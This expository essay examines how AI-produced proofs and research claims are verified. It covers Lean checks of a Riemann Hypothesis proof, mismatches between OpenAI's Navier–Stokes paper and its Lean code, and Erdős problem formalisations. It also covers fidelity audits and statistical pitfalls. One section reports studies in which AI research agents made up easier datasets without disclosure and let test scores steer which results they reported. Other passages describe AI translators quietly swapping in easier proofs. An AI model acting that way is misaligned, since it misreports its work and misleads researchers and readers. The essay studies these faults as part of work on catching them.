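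The first thing to settle was the statement. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis covers every complex number s and amounts to this:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because the sum has no finite value at 1, while Lean requires a function to have some value everywhere. The definition was in Mathlib well before Alpöge's announcement, so he could not have shaped it to suit his proof. More than a year earlier, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that produced the definition.

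Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent the day of the release checking the library with the help of Claude Code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results as of 22:05 UTC:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Compare Mathlib and its supporting libraries with the official copies | All 8,700 files identical, byte for byte |
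| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Send every compiled file through the official kernel again | No rejections |
| Check the full export with nanoda | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Check the full export with con-leche | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Check every compiled file with lean4lean | All accepted |
| Match the five theorems to the challenge file with con-leche | All five match |
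| Check the full export with the official kernel | Still running |
| Run the complete comparator | Still running; the statement and axiom checks had passed |

Comparing the Mathlib files rules out a doctored library in which "zeta" means something else. The axiom list shows that Alpöge did not assume the hypothesis or leave a gap with `sorry`. The list also contains no axioms from compiled evaluation; the kernel itself carried out the proof's long calculations. Five files exceeded lean4lean's normal step limit on such calculations but passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

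Older versions of con-leche and con-ron, supplied with Lean 4.36, could not check the export because they did not support one kind of type that the proof uses. They neither accepted nor rejected the proof. The successful run used a newer version of con-leche.

Sutherland compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, which contains the summer's kernel fixes but still has the text-handling bug that produced the false check marks for Fermat's theorem. This is a good reason to give the exported proof more weight than the compilation. The Rust program nanoda does not use the faulty function, and Sutherland tells readers to build con-leche with Lean 4.36, which has the fix.

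Other people can repeat the work. The export is a 7.7 GB download that expands to 61.6 GB, and Sutherland published the SHA-256 hash of each file. The con-leche check needs about 50 GB of memory, which is more than most laptops have but which a university department could easily provide.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November, eight days before the release: the theorem must be stated correctly, the code must compile, it must prove the theorem as stated, and the proof must be valid. By then, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export, and two separate tools had matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement.

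Accounts of the later checks differ. The communities wrote on 21 November that the official kernel and con-ron had checked the export. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a news report of 22 November, described the official kernel's run on the full export and the end-to-end check as still in progress. The report appears to follow Sutherland's log, while the communities may have relied on other people's runs. In any case, the official kernel had accepted every compiled file, and nanoda and con-leche had accepted the export.

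Reports also differ on which checkers have a soundness proof. The joint statement says that con-leche and con-ron have a formal proof, "relative to set theory", that they cannot accept a false proof. Mint (2026) repeated this but left out "relative to set theory". De Moura's description is more precise, since con-ron's guarantee comes from its link to con-leche. The checkers nanoda and lean4lean had no complete published soundness proofs, but they support the result because they are separate programs that also accepted the proof.

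The verified result covers Riemann's original hypothesis and extends it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7. It does not cover the wider families of functions that the term "generalised Riemann hypothesis" sometimes includes.

### Acceptance before understanding

Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of a problem with the proof was "approximately zero", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. He and the other experts reached this view within about a day, before anyone had understood the whole argument. The referees of the Kepler proof had instead tried to follow its argument.

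Alpöge wrote in his note that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". HeadTopics reports that he chose the research direction, but that Claude contributed important ideas towards the end. It also reports that he does not fully understand some of the methods, which are outside his field. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo soon posted a draft explanation for other mathematicians, who also want to know why the hypothesis is true.

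Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that having one computer program check another's work is not circular, because the two programs are of very different kinds. A language model produces text from statistical patterns, while a kernel applies a short list of exact rules. The case for accepting the proof rests on those rules and on agreement between several kernels, so it would be just as strong if the proof had come from an unknown source.

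The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has a slower procedure. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Even if a suitable paper had appeared that day, the institute could not have considered an award before November 2028.

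## Whether the thing checked is the claim that was made

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to match with its formal version because Mathlib already contained an agreed statement of it. Most claims have no agreed formal version, and a paper makes many smaller claims on the way to its main theorem. Somebody has to translate these claims into Lean, and Lean checks only the translation.

Eigner and colleagues set two standards for such a translation. It is statement-faithful if it establishes exactly the claim that was made, which the patient script did not do. In a theorem, this standard also covers the order of "for every" and "there is", because "for every number there is a larger one" is true, while "there is a number larger than every number" is false. Everything the claim names must also exist. A translation is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. A statement-faithful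 translation is enough for checking whether a theorem is true, but checking whether an author's written proof is correct requires a translation that meets both standards.

### A wrong proof with a correct Lean version

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use a school-level example to show how the two standards come apart. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

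is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and adds that both factors are nonnegative. Both steps are wrong. Multiplying out the factors gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. At x = 0, for instance, p(x) is 1 but the supposed factorisation gives −1.

The researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to write this proof in Lean. The model returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², instead. A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows. Lean correctly accepted the model's proof, but an author who took this as approval of the original written proof would publish a false factorisation.

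An AI system may also replace a correct argument with a different one. Another example concerns a symmetric matrix A, a square table of numbers that is unchanged when its rows and columns trade places. The theorem is that the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof first changes the coordinates so that all off-diagonal entries of A become zero. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof skips this step and adds up the squares of the original entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the sum is a² + 2b² + c², which can't be negative. Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the shorter one.

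Bastounis and colleagues attribute these substitutions to the usual translation process. An AI system receives a formal statement and a written proof, and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the statement. No step compares the code with the written proof. If the written proof contains a real error, Lean will reject any faithful translation, so the system can succeed only by departing from the text.

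Translating the finished Lean proof back into English doesn't remove the problem, because someone must then check that the translation matches the Lean proof and that the translation's reasoning matches the original.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can blow up. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents completed the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The written proof is 165 pages long, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI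 Agents In 88 Hours?*

The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, labelled A to D, and OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. As described in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the final theorems of the Lean code match this claim. They state that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no suitable smooth solution lasts forever. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without an outside force, which this result does not address. The Quanta Magazine headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) therefore fits the official wording, but many readers may take it to mean more than OpenAI proved.

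Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. That is reasonable for the theorem as stated in the Lean code. To find out whether it also holds for the 165-page written proof, Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of that proof with the code. They describe two mismatches in detail.

One is in a bound on the solution of an auxiliary equation. The equation gives the rate F at which an unknown function φ changes in one fixed direction, and the task is to find φ. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions of the bound are:

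- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean bound is weaker because it involves one more derivative of F, which can be much larger than the others. If F is a wave that oscillates 100 times across a domain of length 1, each derivative is 2π × 100, or about 628, times larger than the one before. With equal constants, the Lean bound would then be about 628 times looser.

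The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs split F into waves and add up their contributions to φ. In the paper, solving the equation can multiply the contribution of a wave with frequency k by about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by kᵐ. Bounding m + 4 derivatives of F gives a factor of 1/kᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k is roughly proportional to k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a lemma whose terms shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires a fifth derivative. By this count the paper's bound looks correct, but Lean has not checked it.

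The other mismatch is in a proof that two supposed solutions must be the same. The proof subtracts one from the other and shows that the difference in velocity is zero. On the way, it needs a bound on the effect of the pressure difference near the edge of a large region of radius R. Let B measure the size of the velocity difference in the region, and A how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The bounds are:

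- Paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree, since dividing R^(−3/4) by R gives R^(−7/4). The rest differs because A appears only in the Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues see no way to remove it and recover the paper's bound. The paper cites a published theorem about the operation that recovers pressure from velocity. The Lean proof needs only a simpler property of that operation, but its approach introduces A. Lean doesn't accept citations, so the AI system may have chosen facts that were easier to prove from scratch. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at "almost every" moment, a technical term that allows negligible exceptions.

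Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code supports the theorem. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but argue that it still needs ordinary peer review. This is fair, but the Lean code can make the review easier. Lean has confirmed any lemma in the paper that matches one in the code, so referees can concentrate on the others.

The two mismatches do not show how many others there are, because the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in steps that already concerned them. They checked the results by hand but did not count how many of the paper's lemmas match the code. Based only on a preliminary look, they also predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

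Shortly after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that the proof had not been independently verified or accepted by the Clay Institute. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Official recognition would take at least two years from publication, under the same rules as for the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the undecidability theorem rules out

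Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses a sentence with a hidden assumption. Suppose a textbook contains an endless list of polynomial equations, each with a whole number n and several unknowns. The author picks one and defines N as the smallest n for which it has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is simple algebra, provided that N exists. The argument has six steps:

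1. If the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist. The remark is then about nothing, and no Lean theorem can express it faithfully.
2. A perfect translator would therefore translate the remark if N exists and decline if it does not.
3. Its choice would reveal, for every equation on the list, whether N exists.
4. Equations of this kind can imitate computer programs. For any program, there is an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on the input n.
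5. For that equation, N exists exactly when some input makes the program run forever. No method can decide this for all programs. It is even harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program stops on one given input and which no program can solve in general.
6. A perfect translator therefore cannot exist.

The researchers produce harder and harder versions of the problem by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N. This is what they mean by their informal statement that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

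Lean may accept a statement about N even when N does not exist. For example, the equation x + y − n = 0 always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so it has no N. A translator may define N with Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, which returns 0 if the set is empty. Then N = 0 and r = 1, and the remark becomes 4 = 4. Lean accepts this, although the textbook's sentence was meaningless.

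The theorem shows that every translator must fail on some text of this kind, but not how often translators fail on ordinary papers. Authors usually prove that an object exists before they use it, and a referee can ask for that proof if it is missing. The theorem also applies only to a translator that must always either translate or correctly declare that no translation is possible. A translator allowed to answer "undecided" could avoid this mistake by translating the remark only after finding a proof that N exists. It would sometimes leave a meaningful sentence untranslated, but that is much less harmful.

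The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code. Anyone who finds the two bounds and can read both can see the change from m + 4 to m + 5. This takes skill and time, but it doesn't require a program that can't exist.

Actual translations are better evidence of what goes wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. These reports show that translations can compile while misstating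 most or all of a book's claims, but they cover only the books that the critics chose to open, so they do not give an error rate for the whole library.

### Checking only the theorem

Readers who only want to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the written argument. They have to check the final statement and the definitions it uses, and the kernel checks the rest.

Kevin Buzzard gives a good example in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. In July 2026 a colleague told him that an AI model had found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question by Alexander Grothendieck about group schemes, which are geometric relatives of groups. In an ordinary group of four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. The model had found a group scheme of order 4 where the corresponding rule fails.

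Buzzard declined to read the 12-page AI-written argument and asked for a Lean version, which another model produced within four hours. He first looked through its 1,076 lines for code that might damage his computer. He then confirmed in less than five minutes that the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib, that it stated the existence of the counterexample, and that the proof compiled. He could trust Mathlib's definitions to match the ones mathematicians normally use.

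A theorem that depends on the author's own definitions takes longer to check. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) describes trying to state theorems about rearrangements of the numbers 0 to n − 1 in HOL Light, another proof assistant. His first idea needed a special function for looking up values, and he would have had to convince readers that he had not defined it wrongly or made the theorem vacuous. (A vacuous theorem is true because it covers no cases. "Every even prime above 2 is a square" is vacuous because there are no such primes.) HOL Light's author suggested treating each rearrangement as one of all the natural numbers that leaves n and everything above it in place. This used the existing concept of a function, so readers had one fewer definition to check.

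This kind of reading requires some knowledge of Lean. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, wrote that people who do not know Lean cannot know what they have formalised. Fortnow observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow. The Lean statement may then be the only precise version of the claim available for some time.

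### Open problems solved in an easier version

A formal statement can match what an author wrote and still miss the problem that mathematicians want to solve. Many examples come from the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed in number theory and combinatorics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects these problems on a website. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes worded them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

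In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), Buzzard asked for someone familiar with the problem to confirm the formal statement before people got excited. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two problem collections from 1997. But an earlier paper contains a harder version, and the AI proof appeared to establish nothing about it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 too and miswritten it. If so, the Lean statement matches what Erdős wrote but not what he meant, and a reader could not detect the mismatch from his wording alone.

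Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe similar complications in a larger project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine statements, which belonged to seven problems, but only four of the seven problems were unambiguously settled:

| Problem | What the formal proofs settled |
|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | The whole problem |
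| 26 | The whole problem, because the system disproved a weaker claim that would follow from the original |
| 12 | Two of three parts |
| 138 | Only a variant, which Erdős had also posed |
| 741 | Two of three readings of the word "density" in one part |

"Density" in Problem 741 can mean several things, and each meaning gives a different claim. To find the density of a set of whole numbers, mathematicians take the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set, and see what value it approaches as N grows. The even numbers, for example, have density 1/2. For some sets the share never settles to one value, so mathematicians also use upper density, the highest value the share keeps coming close to, and lower density, the lowest. The AI system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The question for lower density is still open, so a headline saying the system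 had "solved" the problem would leave out that the answer depends on which density is meant.

People can reduce this risk by settling the statement before the AI system starts. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the Lean proof for Erdős problem 367 but wrote the final statement by hand to prevent the AI from exploiting a loophole.

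Adamczewski and Bloom apply the same principle to a test of AI systems on unsolved Erdős problems. The test has 68 formal conjectures. Fifty come from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind, and when the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. The researchers used AI to write the other 18 statements, and Bloom reviewed each one. A system succeeds only if it proves or disproves exactly the stored statement, which the researchers check with the comparator. Of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* states that a solution that passes is trustworthy if the problem statement is correct. The correctness of the statements in this test depends largely on the judgement of one expert, Bloom.

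### Software tests with the same weakness

Programmers face a similar problem when they use tests to decide whether code meets a requirement. Suppose the requirement is to find the median, the middle value of a sorted list. A program that sorts the list and returns the entry just above the halfway point is correct for 1, 2, 9. For 1, 2, 4, 9, it returns 4, but the median is 3, the average of 2 and 4. The program will still pass every test if the tests use only lists of odd length.

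In 2023, Liu, Xia, Wang and Zhang's EvalPlus project found this kind of weakness in a standard set of tests for AI-written code. When they made the tests more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct failed, as Eigner and colleagues recount.

Tests can also reject correct work. If the task is to find a shortest route between two cities and two routes tie, a test that accepts only the one in the answer key will reject an equally correct answer. Adamczewski and Bloom report a case from another collection of open mathematical problems, each with its own checking program. In July 2026 the organisers withdrew two problems because the checkers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

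Unlike tests, which check only a sample of cases, a formal proof covers every case in the statement. Trying to prove in Lean that the program returns the median of every list would have exposed the fault above, provided the definition of "median" was right for even-length lists.

### An audit of the translation

Eigner and colleagues propose a *fidelity audit*, a fixed procedure for comparing artefacts with claims. It starts with the author's exact words, and the researchers freeze the list of claims before any tool runs so that an AI system cannot replace a difficult claim with an easier one unnoticed. If several tools will check a claim, the AI system writes the code for each from the frozen sentence, because translating one tool's code for the next would copy any misreading.

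The auditor, who may be a person or an AI system, sees the source text, the frozen claims and the finished artefacts, but not the reasoning of the system that built them. Two methods are especially useful for finding mismatches. In a *literal back-translation*, the auditor describes in plain language what the code does, for example "the code checks the identity for a = 2 and b = 3 only", and compares this with the claim. In a *perturbation test*, the auditor changes one condition, constant or data item and reruns the check. If the condition in the cubic example becomes x ≥ −2, the theorem is false because p(−2) = −9, so a check that still passed would never have included the condition.

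Neither method is complete. A back-translation can be unfaithful, and the perturbation test would not reveal the changed factorisation in the cubic example, because the new proof does depend on x ≥ −1. The auditor has to compare the steps of the two proofs to find that change.

Each claim then receives one of five verdicts, which the cubic example can illustrate:

| Verdict | Meaning | A case in which it would apply |
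|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The auditor found no difference | The author's factorisation is correct and the Lean proof uses it |
| Proof changed | The claim holds by a different argument | The Lean proof corrects the author's factorisation |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | The Lean theorem covers only x ≥ 1 |
| Undecided | The auditor cannot establish whether the two match | The text does not make clear which numbers x may be |
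| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | The translator keeps the wrong factorisation and Lean rejects it |

If more than one verdict applies, the auditor reports the most serious. A changed statement is the most serious, ahead of a failed proof, because readers would mistake it for an answer to the author's question.

The procedure reserves four decisions for people:

1. Before the run, the researcher states the claims, the conditions for accepting them and any reading that the system must not choose by itself.
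2. After the tools have run, the researcher reviews how the system read ambiguous claims and any back-translation that matches only in part.
3. After the audit, the researcher decides what to do about each open mismatch. The options are to try again, to accept it with a label, to approve an amended claim or to stop with a negative verdict.
4. At the end, the researcher accepts or rejects the verdicts, decides what to change in the paper and confirms the record of who made which decisions.

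In October 2026 Eigner and colleagues ran the tool-checking stage on two short claims. One was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The other was that the largest value of xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the second claim is false if 0.37 is an exact number and true if it is a rounded one. The system did not pick the favourable reading but tested both:

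| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | Proved | Proved, with one step outside the tool | Proved |
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

The back-translation of MATLAB's proof of the first claim showed that MATLAB had checked the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6, but that the argument that these cover every n appeared only in a comment written by the AI system. For the other claim, MATLAB found the right value but could not prove that it was the maximum. A person still has to say which reading the author intended. If the author meant an exact value, the paper should give 1/e.

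The three tools took about a minute and a half in total. Eigner and colleagues did not run the fidelity audit on this example, and have not measured how many mismatches it would find or how much human time it would need. One AI system wrote the code for all three tools, so the same misreading could affect them all. Eigner and colleagues suggest testing the method on claims whose correct verdicts are already known. Such a test could include the wrong cubic factorisation and the weakened Navier–Stokes bound, both of which Lean alone would miss.

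## What a correct run or proof leaves open about the world

Checking a theorem can end when a sound kernel accepts the proof and a reader confirms that the formal statement matches the author's. An empirical claim needs more, because it is about patients, plants or materials, and the computer has only a record of them. Suppose the researchers in the patient study fix their script so that it keeps all 1,000 rows and prints an average recovery time of 13.66 days. They correct the text to match, and an auditor finds no difference between text and code. The patients' actual average recovery time may still have been shorter or longer.

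### What the data file records

The hospitals may have recorded the date a clerk closed each patient's file instead of the date the patient recovered. If files were closed three days after recovery on average, the true figure is 10.66 days. Re-running the analysis will still give 13.66, and so will independent analysts using their own methods, because they all start from the same dates.

The sample may also differ from the people the claim is about. If 4,000 others with the same illness recovered at home in five days on average, the average for everyone is (1,000 × 10.66 + 4,000 × 5) / 5,000, or 6.13 days. Adding more hospital patients would make the hospital average more precise without bringing it any closer to 6.13.

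A dispute over an automated chemistry laboratory shows how hard a measurement problem can be to settle. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders, then measure the pattern of peaks produced when atoms in the crystalline product scatter X-rays. Software compares this pattern with the one predicted for the target compound to determine whether the synthesis worked, and changes the recipe if it didn't. The team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, and two more with human help.

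Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 products and concluded that none was new. Their main objection is that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the target compounds. A-Lab's targets were computer-predicted ordered compounds, in which each element has its own positions in the crystal. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random.

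Chemists can often use X-rays to distinguish a new compound from a known one, but not always. Electrons scatter X-rays, so swapping two metals with very similar numbers of electrons hardly changes the pattern. To establish a new compound, a chemist therefore has to show both that the measured pattern closely matches the prediction and that known compounds don't explain it equally well.

Szymanski and colleagues revised their A-Lab paper in 2026. *Author Correction* (2026) explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the revised title replaces "novel" with "inorganic". The team re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, but found the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the platform's training data by mistake. The re-analysis, which passed peer review, is good evidence against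 gross errors by the software. It is weaker evidence on disorder, because it relied on the same kind of measurement, which cannot always distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. Re-running the original software would not have resolved the disagreement, which was about what the patterns meant.

The problem has continued since the dispute. In *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) discusses MatterGen, a Microsoft system that predicted an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. When chemists tried to make it, the product was disordered.

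### Leaks, metrics and new settings

In machine learning, a test set measures how well a system handles new cases only if the system was not trained on the answers. Suppose researchers photograph each plant several times and divide the photographs at random between training and testing. Of the 1,000 test photographs, 300 show plants that are also in the training data, and the system labels all of them correctly. It labels 80% of the other 700 correctly, or 560. The paper reports an accuracy of 86%, and re-running the code gives the same figure, but farmers with new plants should expect 80%. Putting all photographs of a plant in the same set would prevent this error, which is called *data leakage*.

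A score can also be correct but unsuitable for the purpose. In the earlier example of 900 healthy and 100 diseased leaves, the new classifier raised nine fewer false alarms than the baseline but missed three more diseased leaves. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so the new classifier scored higher. If a missed diseased leaf costs a farmer more than three times as much as a false alarm, the baseline is the better choice.

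The same gain may disappear in a new setting. If half the leaves in a field are diseased, accuracy is the average of the scores for the two classes, and the baseline had the higher average. Those scores would probably change too, because light, cameras and plant varieties differ between fields. A re-run on the original photographs cannot show any of this.

### The best of twenty runs

Selective reporting can produce a false gain even with a sound test set and a suitable metric. Suppose an AI system tries 20 variants of a photograph classifier, all with a true accuracy of 80.8%. This is the share they would classify correctly given an unlimited supply of photographs. The score in a single run varies around this by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The system runs each variant once and reports the highest score.

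If the 20 scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest will be 1.87 standard deviations above the true value on average. The expected result is

80.8 + 1.87 × 0.4 ≈ 81.55.

A paper that compares this with a well-established baseline of 80.8% will report a gain of about 0.75 points where none exists. If the authors publish the winning code with its seed, and the software and hardware are the same, a re-run will give exactly the same score. The false gain grows with the number of attempts, although more and more slowly:

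| Variants tried | Expected excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 |

Few human researchers would train 1,000 variants by hand, but an AI system with enough computing time could.

A complete run log would expose the problem, because it would typically contain 20 scores between about 80.05% and 81.55%, averaging about 80.8%. The winning run looks convincing on its own because a single run would score that high only about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 runs would do so is about 46%.

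Fresh test data would work even without the log. On new photographs, the winner's expected score falls to 80.8%, although a single fresh score still varies by chance. Rerunning the winner with new seeds on the old test set is a weaker check. This removes the luck of one run, but in practice a variant may have won partly because it suits those particular photographs, an advantage it would keep.

The usual precaution is to set aside a third group of examples, the *validation set*. Researchers use it to choose among the variants and then run only the winner on the test set. This selection inflates the winner's validation score but not its test score. The precaution works only if nobody chooses again after seeing the test score.

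### Faults that the finished paper hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, make such mistakes. They invented a task because existing datasets might have been in the models' training data. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

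One test for leakage flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a perfect classifier could then match only about 80% or 70% of them, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the labels. AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and scored 100% in three of them. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up an easier dataset, rather than looking at the test labels, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither.

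The systems also chose datasets poorly. Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when the list left out previous scores. When the list included the best previous score for each dataset, the easiest level's share of its choices rose from 18% to 47%.

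To test how the systems choose metrics, the researchers defined two equally valid scores and arranged the errors so that one would look better. Neither system consistently picked the better-looking score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which score the instructions listed first, and AI Scientist v2 used neither score in 16 of 40 runs and reported something else. A reader of the finished paper could not tell this carelessness from deception.

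The most serious finding is that both systems let test scores influence which experiment they select, which is the error in the example of the 20 variants. Each system has an internal step that scores candidate experiments and picks one to continue with or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidates, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate that was worst on training and validation data had the best test score. If the step did not use test scores, its choices would have stayed the same. AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate in none of 200 trials before the reversal and in 49% of trials after it. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

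Luo and colleagues also had a language model look for these faults in sets of projects, half of which were faulty. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. This supports asking authors for logs, but the model still raised a false alarm for 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given fault, more than three quarters of the model's alarms for that fault would be false. The researchers had planted some of the faults by editing code and logs, which left traces that an auditor could find. The systems and the auditing model date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

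Reviewers often do not have a run's logs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that developers had released code for 83% of 24 research systems but seeds or execution traces for only 38%.

### A theorem about causes

Some researchers now use formal proof in empirical fields. *CausalSmith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes an AI research system that proposes theorems about causal inference, the study of what would change if somebody intervened. The system proves them in Lean using Causalean, a library of 8,179 formal definitions and theorems. Of 144 recorded runs, 14 ended with a result that the system's own checks accepted as sound, new and fully proved.

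The strongest of these results concerns the *adjustment formula*, which estimates the effect of a treatment from data in which nobody assigned it at random. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to severely ill patients, and the outcome is recovery within two weeks:

| Severity | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (600 patients) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 408 of 480 (85%) | 5 points |
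| Severe (400 patients) | 176 of 320 (55%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 20 points |

Overall, 64.5% of treated patients recovered, compared with 77.9% of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful. But the treated group contained far more severe cases. The adjustment formula compares like with like. It takes the difference within each severity group, or *stratum*, and weights it by that group's share of all patients:

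τ = Σ pₖ (μ₁ₖ − μ₀ₖ) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 points.

Here pₖ is the share of patients in stratum k, and μ₁ₖ and μ₀ₖ are the recovery rates with and without the drug. The sum equals the drug's average effect if three assumptions hold:

1. Each patient's recorded outcome is the one that results from the treatment they are recorded as receiving (*consistency*).
2. Every stratum contains both treated and untreated patients (*overlap*).
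3. Within a stratum, the treated and untreated patients would have recovered at the same rate if they had all received the same treatment (*conditional exchangeability*).

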